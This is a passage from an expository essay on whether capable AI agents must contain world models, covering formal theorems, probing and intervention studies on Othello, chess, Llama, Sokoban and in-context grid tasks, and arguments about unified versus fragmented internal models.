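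Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanging one. Richens and colleagues note that a transition function can describe how two variables change together without showing which affects the other. An agent could use such a function to predict barometer readings and rain well. But to predict the weather after someone moved the barometer's needle by hand, it would have to know that the reading doesn't cause the weather.

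The 2024 proof also has a major restriction, because it covers only tasks in which the agent's decision can't affect the part of the world that determines its success. For example, deciding to carry an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains. Such tasks include classification and many forecasting problems, but not a robot's task of moving objects so that it can reach them later.

### Random choices and hidden states

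Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent never acts randomly and always sees the current state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) first allows random policies. An agent that flips a fair coin to choose between the two buttons will succeed at least half as often as the best policy, but its choices reveal nothing. The proof for random policies therefore requires δ to be below one half. Its guarantee is also weaker, with the maximum error rising from about 0.075 to 0.12 for 50 attempts, a failure rate of 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5.

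Cifuentes also proves that much simpler goals are enough when the agent isn't random. "At most 15 successes in 50 attempts" is a complicated goal because every possible order of successes and failures counts as a separate alternative. The observer can instead ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. With the lamp, an optimal agent will prefer one success (probability 0.3) to four failures in a row (0.24), but three failures in a row (0.343) to one success. These two choices alone show that the probability of success lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. The simplified algorithm in Richens and colleagues' experiment relied on similar comparisons.

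Cifuentes's most surprising result is a proof that an observer can still recover the true transition probabilities when the agent can't see which state it is in, even if every state looks the same. The proof works because the goals still refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent needs skill only to choose the right button at the start. After that, it can move at random and will eventually pull the lever ten times, even if it can't see the lever or the lamp, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it.

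Cifuentes acknowledges that this is odd. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, and every state looked the same, the agent could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

#### What an agent must know when it can see only part of the world

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studies goals that are bets on whether a given sequence of actions will lead to a particular observation. Different hidden worlds can produce the same observations, so low regret on these bets doesn't generally reveal the hidden transition probabilities. This is consistent with Cifuentes's result because the goals there refer to the states themselves.

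Even perfect bets don't reveal how likely an agent thinks an event is, because it will bet on the event whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi therefore adds lotteries with known odds. If the agent prefers betting on the event to a lottery that wins 70% of the time, but prefers an 80% lottery to betting on the event, it must be treating the event's probability as between 70% and 80%. He proves that if an agent has low average regret over a series of such choices, the choices reveal its approximate predictions.

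He also proves that the agent needs memory. Suppose a robot has seen someone put a key in either a red box or a blue box, and can no longer see which one holds it. If its memory is identical in the two cases, it will place the same bet on where the key is, and the bet will be bad in one of them. Suppose the correct bets are opposite and each has at least a 90% chance of winning. If confusions like this make up a tenth of the test cases, the robot's average regret must be at least 4.4%.

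This is a reason to expect something like the belief states that researchers have found in transformers. But Nayebi's theorem covers only the distinctions that the bets test. An agent that kept a record of everything it had seen would also satisfy the theorem, without condensing that record into beliefs.

### How realistic the premises are

Richens and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't require competence at every possible goal; n suitable goals are enough for each transition probability. But these goals are very specialised. With no deadline, an agent can keep trying until it gets back to the lever, so the hard part is judging how often the lamp will light. The premise therefore comes fairly close to assuming that the agent can answer questions about transition probabilities. The theorem is still informative, because it shows exactly how accurate the answers must be, whatever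 the agent's architecture. But an agent could be very useful without ever facing such goals, especially if it can usually try the lever a few times before committing itself.

Nayebi assumes good performance on average, which is easier to meet than good performance on every goal, but his guarantee is weaker. His bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states average 0.05, so an agent that always bet on "at most k" would have an average regret of only about 5% on long goals, even if it knew nothing else about the world. Low average regret is therefore good evidence of a detailed model only if it is well below the regret from always making that bet.

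The assumption of a finite world is harmless in a board game but more troublesome elsewhere. A room that takes 100 yes-or-no facts to describe has about 10³⁰ possible states. Almost any particular next state will be extremely unlikely, so an error bound above 0.01 is too loose to reveal much about its probability. A coarser description could include only whether the lamp is on, but the lamp's behaviour might then depend on something it omits, such as a worn wire, and the transition probabilities would no longer be fixed.

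The theorem also assumes that the agent can return to every state and that transition probabilities never change. Real actions often have permanent effects, so a robot can't learn how a particular vase falls by dropping it 50 times, and real transition probabilities change over time. These limits don't show that agents in more realistic worlds can do without a model. Richens and colleagues expect such worlds to make long-term competence harder, and they argue that where no agent can learn the dynamics well enough, none can guarantee success at long goals. That is plausible, but their theorem doesn't cover those worlds.

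### Encoding a model without using it

Richens and colleagues also concede that their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan or for anything else.

An agent could, for example, store a list of which button to press for each goal. An observer could work out the lamp's probability from the point where the list changes from "right" to "left". But the agent would only look up entries, without calculating anything from that probability. As with the Othello table, such a list would be too large to be practical, but the theorem places no limit on the agent's size.

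Richens and colleagues extract a world model from an agent's choices across thousands of goals. They write that a sufficiently capable agent must encode this model in its activations, since the activations determine its actions, but this is true only in a loose sense. When the agent faces one goal, its activations need only enough information to choose an action, and the rest of the model can stay in the weights. The theorem is therefore a reason to look for a world model inside a capable agent, but it doesn't establish what form the model takes or whether a simple probe could read it.

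They also criticise using interventions on activations to establish that an agent has a world model. In their view, expecting the agent to adapt correctly to such changes already assumes that it has a causal model, so the argument risks being circular. This seems too strong, because researchers can change a representation to find out whether the agent responds correctly, without assuming that it will.

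The theorem strongly supports the claim that a capable agent's behaviour carries accurate information about its world, at least where its premises hold, but it supports much less strongly the claim that the agent represents and uses that information. Brooks could accept the theorem and still maintain that intelligence needs no explicit representations, since the agent's knowledge might consist of a very large number of reflexes.

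### One extracted model, many separate answers

The observer puts the extracted transition probabilities together in one table, so the result looks like a single model. In the world with 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, and the algorithm estimates each from a separate set of goals. It doesn't require the estimates for an action in a given state to add up to 1.

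If the agent is good enough, its probability estimates will nearly add up to 1, since each must be close to the true probability and the true probabilities add up to 1. The estimates are consistent because they all describe the same world, but they could still come from unconnected parts of the agent. An agent made of 2,000 specialists, each modeling one transition, would satisfy the theorem as long as something passed each goal to the right specialist.

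To expose such a patchwork, a researcher would have to correct one fact and check whether every plan that depends on it changes, as with the doorway on the vacuum cleaner's two floor plans. Theorem 1 doesn't cover this test because it assumes fixed transition probabilities.

The 2024 theorem comes closer, because it requires the agent to adjust when something in the world changes. But each problem contains only one decision, so the theorem doesn't show that the same correction would carry over to the agent's other tasks.

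Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers what the agent believes, even if its beliefs are wrong. They require the agent's choices to be nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than requiring the agent to succeed in the real world. The same algorithm then recovers that model to within the same error. But this variant assumes that one model accounts for all the agent's choices, so it can't be evidence that such a model exists.

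Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret on distinct groups of tasks must have a memory that preserves the distinctions that matter for each group. In a blog post also called *What Capable Agents Must Know*, he describes this as a proof that the agent must have "informational modularity". The result doesn't favour a patchwork over a single model, because one shared memory could preserve all the distinctions just as separate modules could.

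He also proves that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks, and neither remembers more than the tasks require, their memory states correspond one to one. This can be true even if one agent stores the location of the key as part of a map of the room and the other assigns an arbitrary number to each situation.

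## World models found inside trained networks, and whether they are used

Researchers can't tell from proofs about behaviour what is inside a network, so they have to look with probes and interventions. The best-known results come from papers published from 2022 to 2024 on networks that learned board games. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but the results are still unusually clear because the researchers knew the exact state of the board after every move.

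### Finding the Othello board

To test whether the Othello network made so few illegal moves because it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games, but the network's error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, with a lowest error rate of 20.4%, compared with 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer reached 1.7% on the trained network and never got below 25% on the untrained one. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a linear form.

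Nanda and colleagues found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Let *m* be 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *s* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. If 1 stands for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

colour = m × s

The colour is the product of *m* and *s*, which a weighted sum can't reproduce, so a linear probe fails to find it even if both numbers are easy to read. When Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of colour, accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%. Guessing the most common colour for each square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%.

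This way of describing the board suits the game because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Some parts of the network's attention mechanism used only the mover's own past moves, and others used only the opponent's. The network's representation of the board was linear, but researchers who tested only for the colours would have missed this.

### Changing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the board by adjusting the activations for the latest move until the probe read one disc as the other colour. A change at a single layer didn't always last, because the next layer could restore the original colour using activations that still reflected the real game. The method worked best when they repeated the change at five successive layers.

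They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board allowed eight moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves left out. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler method, adding a fixed direction, taken from their linear probe, to the activations. They also used this method to erase discs.

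| Change to the activations | Average errors without the change | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn over a disc by gradient descent, in reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Turn over a disc by gradient descent, in unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Turn over a disc by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Add a direction after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

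The unreachable positions are boards that legal play can never produce, so the training data could not have contained them. The network's predictions still fitted them just as well.

Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in the second half of the game. This is more surprising, because at that stage the network often computes the legal moves before it computes the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may use several circuits, or that early layers may make a quick guess that later layers refine using the board. The board therefore doesn't fully explain the network's predictions, and later work traced much of the network's play to many narrow rules.

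### Whether the test is circular

A probe that clearly beats its control shows what information a network's activations contain, and an intervention shows that certain outputs depend on that information in the situations tested. Richens and colleagues object that interventions risk being circular, because expecting the right response already assumes a causal model.

In the Othello experiments, however, the expected moves come from the rules of the game, which an ordinary program can apply to the altered board. The network could have failed to produce them. If its predictions hadn't depended on the board representation, they would have stayed close to the legal moves in the real game, averaging about 2.7 errors when checked against the altered board. If the change had only damaged the network, the predictions would have fitted neither board.

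A more serious worry is that the change might promote certain moves directly, without changing any representation of the board. The results from adding a direction make this unlikely. The direction for a given square is the same in every position, but its effect on the legal moves should depend on the surrounding discs, because turning over one disc can make a corner move legal in one game and illegal in another. A fixed push towards particular moves couldn't match the legal moves across 1,000 test positions.

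Negative results are harder to interpret. If a network doesn't respond correctly to an intervention, it may have no world model, or it may have an accurate one and use it badly. The intervention may also have missed part of the model, or a later layer may have undone it. Even a successful intervention provides no evidence about outputs that nobody tested.

### Chess and the players behind the moves

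Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on championship games, a much smaller data set than the random games. In this network, 5.17% of top predictions were illegal moves, and the best probe misread 9.4% of squares. This raised the possibility that networks form good world models only from huge artificial data sets.

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two networks on 16 million games that people had played online. The networks learned to predict the next character of a game's written record. The larger one, with 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe identified which of 13 possible contents each square had with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a probe of an untrained network.

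Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for it from the activations. After this intervention, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, compared with 40.5% without the intervention, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The intervention was fairly crude. In one example, deleting a pawn also made the other pawns less distinct.

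The network also represented the players' skill, which helps it predict moves because stronger and weaker players choose different ones. A linear probe on the network distinguished weak players from strong ones 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. When Karvonen added a direction for high skill, the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. In ordinary games it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. He suggests that after random opening moves, the network predicts the moves of weak players, although it can predict better ones.

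Yuan and Søgaard report that their seven Othello-playing language models had very similar board features, so the early result doesn't depend on one particular network. But all these experiments concern a small world with exact rules, where almost every prediction depends on the board.

### Maps and dates in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) passed news headlines and the names of places, people and works of art through several of Meta's Llama-2 models. They then fitted linear probes to the activations at the end of each name or headline.

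For the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probes explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world and 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in the coordinates of places within New York City. Asking the model for the coordinates before giving the name made little difference, so the model apparently computes a place's rough location even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

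Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map could come from the probe rather than the model. Suppose the model represented only which country each place was in, with one yes-or-no feature per country. A linear probe could assign the latitude of France to the feature for France, and do the same for every other country. Its predictions would look like a map, even if the model had no information about how the countries were arranged.

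Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on countries left out of the fitting, one at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions fell closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Leaving out the place's country raised this share from 7% to 16% for the largest model, still far below the 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents location, since it might instead have broader features that cover several countries.

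Barenholtz, who had shown that simple word statistics already contain a rough map, also tried a stronger comparison using fixed lists of numbers for whole Wikipedia articles instead of single words. Each list therefore described one identified place or person. A linear function of these lists explained 79% of the variation in places' coordinates, about as much as one using the activations of Pythia-2.8B, an openly available language model. The lists also predicted the year of a person's death about as well as Llama-2-7B's activations did.

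The median error in predicted location was 760 km for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2,450 km for the article lists. Barenholtz then removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. A new probe explained almost none of the overall variation in coordinates, but within countries its predictions still had a correlation of 0.55 with latitude. Also removing what the word statistics could predict lowered this correlation only to 0.46. This is some evidence that the activations contain finer geographic information than those statistics do, although the statistics are a weak summary of the information in text.

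None of these comparisons shows whether a model uses its map. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons that tracked location or time and changed their values. In one test, they gave Llama-2-7B a sentence about when someone had written a famous song, film or book, cut off after the "19" of the year. Changing the value of one time neuron changed the predicted decade. In another test, they set single location neurons to zero and looked for where the model's loss increased most. For one neuron, the largest increases were mostly in sentences about climate; for another, they included sentences where the next word was "Europe".

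So at least some predictions depend on neurons that carry information about place or time. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Othello. The researchers didn't change a city's position in the model's internal map and check whether the model's answers about distance, climate and neighbouring cities all changed to match. They also looked for the sentences where the effect was largest, so their results can't show how often the model relies on those neurons.

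### Possible and impossible events

A world model may need to represent what can happen as well as how things are. People can distinguish posting a letter (a probable event) from posting a piano (improbable), posting the Moon (impossible) and posting a Tuesday (inconceivable, because it makes no sense). *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) looks for these distinctions in language models, using directions in the activations that separate each category from the next. It compares where sentences fall along these directions with people's ratings of the same sentences.

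Positions along the direction from probable to improbable correlated very well with how likely people thought the events were, and less well with the other ratings. The direction from improbable to impossible reflected a mix of likelihood, how easy the event was to imagine, grammar and whether the sentence made sense. The direction from impossible to inconceivable correlated with how easily people could picture the event and whether it involved physical objects or places. *Is This Just Fantasy?* suggests that being able to imagine an event may help people tell the impossible from the inconceivable.

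These correlations make it unlikely that the models represent plausibility only as a single scale from common to rare. But the correlations don't show that a model uses these directions to predict what happens next. Word associations could also explain part of the result, since "post" appears near "letter" far more often than near "Moon".

Barenholtz's other experiments show how much such associations can do. Averaging fixed word embeddings, ignoring word order, correctly identified which of 12 emotions a short story was about in 41% to 51% of cases, even though the stories were written to avoid naming the emotion. Always choosing the most common emotion would have been right 11% of the time. The same comparison would be a useful control for plausibility. An even better control would pair possible events that writers rarely describe with impossible ones that are common in fiction.

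### A plan inside a model-free agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, searched an agent that plays Sokoban for predictions of what its own actions will do. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps.

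The agent is model-free, but its behaviour had long suggested planning. Agents of this design solve Sokoban puzzles better than MuZero, and they improve when given more time to compute. Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether this behaviour came from planning or from complicated heuristics. By their definition, a planner must form possible sequences of actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the result influence what it does.

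The agent has three recurrent layers, each with 32 activations for every square of the grid, and runs them three times before each move. Bush and colleagues fitted probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Because the correct answers depend on what the agent does later, the researchers could label the squares only after each game had ended.

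The probes were far more accurate than probes that used the visible board. Each needed only the 32 activations for the square it made a prediction about, and adding those of the surrounding squares helped little. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

They could also watch these plans develop. Some paths grew forward from a box while others grew backward from a target, and several could grow at the same time. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which looks for a route from both ends at once. In one puzzle, the arrows first followed a shorter route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one that worked.

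Finally, they altered the activations that represented the plan. They report that this steered the agent into forming and carrying out plans they had chosen. During training, the plans also appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn to predict the effects of its actions, and use those predictions, without a component built for this, which contradicts the idea that model-free agents only react. But the arrows describe only the agent's upcoming moves and where they will take the boxes. They aren't evidence that the agent could predict the effects of a push it would never consider, as a full transition function would. The agent's designers also gave each square its own activations, so unlike the Othello network, it didn't have to discover the layout of the grid.

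### Worlds described in a prompt

The networks in the board-game and Sokoban experiments learned about one world from millions of examples. A language model working as an agent often has to learn about a new world, such as an unfamiliar codebase, from its prompt, and build a representation of it without any change to its weights.

In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a reversed-dictionary task. Each prompt paired example descriptions with their matching words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word "moon". Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy rose from about 75% with one example to 88% with 24.

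From the middle layers onward, concepts kept much the same arrangement relative to one another within a small part of the activations. This arrangement became more consistent across different sets of examples as the number of examples grew. To test whether the model used the arrangement, Xu and colleagues removed this part of the activations, kept only this part, or replaced it with the corresponding part from another prompt. They compared the effects with those of the same operations on random parts of equal size, and concluded that the model's answers depend on the shared arrangement.

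However, the model had already learned the concepts in this task during training, and the examples mainly showed it what to do with them. Using a map that exists only in the prompt seems to be harder. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) builds on an experiment by Lepori and colleagues from the same year. For example, a four-by-four grid has a different fruit at each point, and the prompt lists the fruits passed on a random walk, one step at a time. The prompt never shows the grid, but fruits next to each other in the list must be neighbours on it.

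Earlier work had found that language models given a walk through a grid of fruits arrange the fruits internally in a way that reflects the grid. Lepori and colleagues asked models to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. The walk doesn't determine which direction counts as right, so they specified it with a few pairs of fruits. Both open and commercial models failed at this task, even when they had represented the grid.

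Matsutani and colleagues added worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, pairs and answer, with the fruits in different places, so a model couldn't copy the positions. Accuracy improved in nine models from seven families. It improved even when the examples used grids of a different shape from the one in the question.

The reason might have been that the examples helped the models build a better map. To check, Matsutani and colleagues fitted a linear probe that turned the activations for each fruit *u* into a short list of coordinates, *z*_u, usually just two numbers. It predicted whether two fruits were neighbours from the distance between them:

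P(u and v are neighbours) = σ(β − ‖z_u − z_v‖²)

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and β is fitted along with the probe. The probe recovered the grid about equally well with and without worked examples in the prompt. But the models stored the map in a different place in each case, so a probe fitted on activations from prompts with examples failed on activations from prompts without them.

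The researchers then removed the map from the activations and, for comparison, removed a random part of the same size. Because some of the map could survive elsewhere in the activations, they refitted the probe and repeated the removal several times. Compared with the random removal, removing the map harmed the model's answers more when the prompt included worked examples. The map was accurate with or without the examples, so a probe alone would not have shown that the answers depended on it more with them.

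The results don't show how the examples help. They might move the map to where later layers can read it, as Matsutani and colleagues suggest, or they might make the question clearer. Some of the improvement came from ruling out wrong answers. The researchers also acknowledge that the comparison with random removal can't show that the map matters more than other information relevant to the task. Still, similar examples also improved results on web tasks, Othello and the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few cases.

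## What a unified model is, and why capable agents might form one

Finding a representation of a board, a map or a plan inside a network doesn't show that the network has only one. A language model might use one representation of Paris to answer a question about distances and another to write about Parisian weather, and a probe could detect both. Popular descriptions tend to leave out this possibility. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, for example, compares a world model to a snow globe that an AI carries inside itself, which makes it sound like a single object.

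A unified model has a high degree of sharing, propagation and consistency. Sharing means that the system uses one internal representation of a thing for every task that involves it. Propagation means that learning or changing a fact in one place changes everything that depends on it. Consistency means that the system's predictions could all be true of one possible world.

A small guest house could lack any one of these three properties and still have the other two. Suppose the receptionist, the cleaner and the cook all need to know when the guests in room 12 are leaving, and each keeps a separate notebook. Whenever guests change their plans, the receptionist phones the other two, who correct theirs. The notebooks always agree and every change reaches everyone, but sharing fails because there are three records of the departure date instead of one.

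Now suppose all three work from one reservation book. On Monday the cook uses it to order the week's breakfasts. On Wednesday the guests in room 12 decide to stay until Sunday. The receptionist updates the book, but nobody changes the breakfast order, which is a failure of propagation. The staff's expectations are still consistent, since they could all come true if the guests in room 12 skipped breakfast.

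In another version, the staff revise every order and cleaning rota as soon as an entry changes, but they inherited the book from a previous owner who had promised room 12 to two couples for the same night. The cook orders breakfast for four and the cleaner puts out four towels. Everyone's plans follow from the same book, but its entries are inconsistent because the couples can't both have the room to themselves. Perfect propagation would make it hard to stay inconsistent for long, since anyone who worked out all the consequences of the entries would notice the clash, but real systems work out only some of the consequences.

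### What unity doesn't require

A unified model can have parts. In his *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis points out that people understand complicated things in pieces, such as a body as organs, tissues and cells. They can also use a picture of the whole economy to predict what will happen to one company without working out the effects on every other company. His ideal model is a hierarchy in which no piece of information appears in more than one place, which is a very strict form of sharing. The robot vacuum cleaner with separate floor plans for the kitchen and the hall could also have a unified model, as long as both plans referred to the same doorway.

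Ruthenis expects these parts to be formatted consistently, but their contents could still contradict each other, just as two weather forecasts with the same layout can.

Networks can have similar internal representations without any of them having a unified model, just as two students who crammed from the same notes can share the same gaps and contradictions. According to The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, people who think language models learn world models cite the tendency of large models to arrive at similar representations. Yuan and Søgaard found very similar board features in seven Othello-playing models, but this doesn't show whether any of them relies on a single board.

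An agent can have a unified model without unified goals, just as two people can use the same map and want to go to different places. *Value systematization* describes how general beliefs absorb narrower ones, as when Euclidean geometry became a special case of a broader geometry, and suggests that something similar happens to values. In Ruthenis's account, an agent pools its knowledge fairly early, while many rules still compete over what to do with it, and combines its goals only later, if at all.

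### The pooling argument

Ruthenis's main argument for expecting a unified model appears in *Value Formation*. It has four steps:

1. Training first produces narrow rules, each of which learns the piece of the world it needs. A circuit that detects cats learns what cats look like, and a circuit that detects mice learns what mice look like, but the network has no common store of what animals look like.
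2. Everything is correlated with everything else. If there is a cat in the room, a mouse is less likely.
3. Pooling the information would therefore improve the agent's predictions.
4. Training favours whatever improves performance, so the agent eventually converges on one explicit world model.

An earlier essay, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, gives a reason to expect training to reward knowledge that has no obvious use yet. A system starts training with no information about what its reward depends on, so it benefits from learning every correlation it can find and then searching among them for the ones relevant to its reward.

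In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis gives an example in which the second step clearly holds. If an AI plays chess and argues with people on separate occasions, it can use two models that never interact. But if it argues with someone *while* playing chess against them, a heated exchange may distract the opponent, and the opponent's style of play may reveal how they think. Each model then contains information useful to the other.

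#### How much pooling is worth

The third step is easy to check in a small case. Suppose a cat visits a kitchen on half of all evenings. A mouse appears on 10% of the evenings when the cat has visited and on 50% of the others. A rule that knows nothing about the cat does best by giving the mouse a probability of 30% every evening, and its average loss is 0.611. A rule that also knows whether the cat has visited has an average loss of 0.509. The saving is the mutual information between the two events:

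saving = H(mouse) − H(mouse | cat) = I(mouse; cat) ≥ 0

This is never negative, and it is zero only when the events are unrelated. So the third step follows from the second, at least for an ideal predictor.

But the saving can be tiny. If the mouse appeared on 29% of the evenings with the cat and 31% of those without, knowing about the cat would save only about 0.0002, less than 1/400 of the previous saving. For weak correlations, the saving shrinks with the square of the difference in probabilities. So even if everything is correlated with everything else, most of those correlations are probably too weak to save much.

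Pooling also uses capacity, because a network needs weights to connect two pieces of knowledge and could use those weights to improve its knowledge of cats instead. Where local rules already do well, an agent with limited capacity may be better off keeping them separate. The expected result is a partly pooled model, in which closely related things are connected and distant ones mostly aren't.

#### Explicit models and linked circuits

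A connection from the circuit that detects cats would also give the mouse rule its whole saving of 0.102, without any common store. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in a discussion with Ruthenis. He asked how an "explicit" world model differs from a set of linked circuits, such as a cat detector that feeds into an animal detector.

Ruthenis answered that the difference is whether a general planner can access the knowledge. His example is a camper who becomes alert on hearing a crunch in the forest at night, without knowing why. The reaction is useful, but the camper can't plan with it. Once the camper understands that the noise might be a predator, they can pitch the tent away from a noisy waterfall, warn their children, and listen for other signs.

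This difference changes the conclusion. Ruthenis accepts that his definition is somewhat circular, because he counts knowledge as part of the world model only if it is consistently formatted and consciously accessible, so the world model is unified partly by definition. Knowledge that fails either condition lies outside it, and the pooling argument doesn't show how much of an agent's knowledge that is.

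Ruthenis could make a better reply by counting connections. Linking every pair among 1,000 circuits would take 499,500 connections, but linking each circuit to one common store would take only 1,000. This favours a common store if most circuits need information from most others, though direct links are more efficient if each circuit needs information from only a few neighbours.

#### Reasoning from what training favours

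Turner also objected that Ruthenis relies heavily on reasoning about selection, which infers what a trained system will contain from what training would favour. This objection applies to the fourth step. Gradient descent may be unable to reach a better design, because every small change along the way has to help. Ruthenis replied that he had tried to consider which small changes would help at each point, not only which final design would be best.

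Ruthenis's own earlier essay gives some support to Turner, though. It describes a case where an early rule earns most of the available reward, so a better rule that appears later can add little and never gains enough influence to replace it. He was writing about rules for action, but the same could happen to knowledge. If the mouse circuit has its own rough way of detecting cats, a shared representation of the cat would improve its predictions only slightly, and training would put little pressure on the circuit to replace the rough version.

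### Limited memory and limited time

A second argument for unity is that agents have limited memory. An agent that stored the kitchen's location separately for cooking, cleaning and fetching water would use three times the memory it needs. Ruthenis makes this point about planning, arguing that if one search algorithm can work on any part of the world model, an agent has no reason to store a separate copy of the algorithm for each purpose. He also argues that the shortest complete description of a large body of data would never repeat itself. The theorem by Zhang and colleagues relies on the same kind of saving. Even Turner partly agrees, since he thinks a preference for simplicity should stop an agent from having five rules that each work out, in slightly different ways, whether it can reach the other side of the room.

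But philosophers often use limited capacity to explain why minds are *not* unified. The two arguments are about different resources. Storing each fact once saves memory, but working out everything that follows from a new fact and checking it against everything else takes time. So limited capacity favours sharing, but it may well work against propagation and consistency.

In *Seeing and believing*, the philosopher Andy Egan argues that fragmentation can make sense even for an agent with unlimited processing power, depending on how the agent forms beliefs. He thinks human perception may be one of the mechanisms that make fragmentation better, because it produces beliefs immediately and is sometimes wrong. Suppose someone glimpses a friend across the street and at once believes that the friend is in town. A fully unified mind would have to give up everything that conflicts with this belief,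 including the knowledge that the friend flew to Japan yesterday. A fragmented mind can keep that knowledge and later use it to correct the mistake.

An artificial agent could have a unified model and still avoid the problem by treating each observation as uncertain evidence, as an ideal predictor does when it updates a belief state. Egan's argument applies to agents that can't do this reliably.

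### A planner that can query everything

Ruthenis's strongest argument is probably about planning. An agent that pursues distant goals can't tell in advance which facts it will need. In his example, the success of a complicated social deception might depend on the weather on Mars. A general planner must therefore be able to access its whole world model and combine any part with any other. In the chess example, such a planner could start an argument to win the game.

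An agent that plans further ahead has to bring together information from a wider area, even if it can summarize much of that information. Suppose every variable in the world depends on three others a moment earlier. Predicting a variable one step ahead then takes three facts, two steps ahead takes up to nine, and ten steps ahead takes up to 59,049. Ruthenis notes that high-level summaries can often reduce this number a great deal.

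However, an agent can draw on everything it knows without having a single model of it all. A librarian can answer questions using 50 reference books that were written separately and disagree in places. Similarly, a planner that consulted several partial models would have to settle only the disagreements that affected its plans. Even MuZero's single learned model seems to be accurate mainly for the moves MuZero is likely to consider.

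Ruthenis admits that the evidence from language models is mixed. In one experiment he cites, editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome changed what it wrote about the tower but not what it wrote about Rome. He suspects the evidence is mixed partly because researchers have missed the unified model that is there, and partly because such a model becomes useful only at a higher level of ability, perhaps once a general planner forms. He may be right, but this makes his view hard to test on systems without such a planner, which is a reason to look at agents that certainly have one.

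### The brain as an example

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, describes the brain in a way that seems to favour a unified model. His *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into large-scale learning algorithms, for example in the cortex, and specific reflexes that evolved in areas such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. On this view, the cortex starts with very little knowledge and learns a predictive model of the world, while older parts of the brain determine what the person finds good or bad. One learning system handles faces, tools and street layouts, so knowledge about one can easily affect predictions about another. Because the drives come from those older parts, this would also be a case of a shared world model without a single goal.

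One learning system could still learn many separate models. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents Byrnes's picture favourably, but it also describes an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific training objectives for different parts of the cortex. If that proposal is right, those parts may learn different things for different purposes, much like the narrow rules in Ruthenis's first step.

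Ruthenis cites Stanislas Dehaene's work on consciousness. As Ruthenis reports it, the brain pools information from all its compartments in distinct events, and these are the moments when people are conscious and can reason generally. In between, the information stays in its compartments, where the brain acts on it with fairly primitive rules. A person's world model would then be unified during these events and fragmented the rest of the time.

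### Fragmented beliefs

Philosophers have argued for decades that people's beliefs are fragmented. *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* cites a 1982 paper by David Lewis as an early defense of this view. Lewis used himself as an example. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions, so he didn't notice that the three were inconsistent.

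Comparing Lewis's three beliefs in pairs would not have exposed the mistake, because any two of them could be true together. A person with only 100 beliefs has 4,950 pairs to check but 161,700 groups of three, so it isn't surprising that people miss some contradictions.

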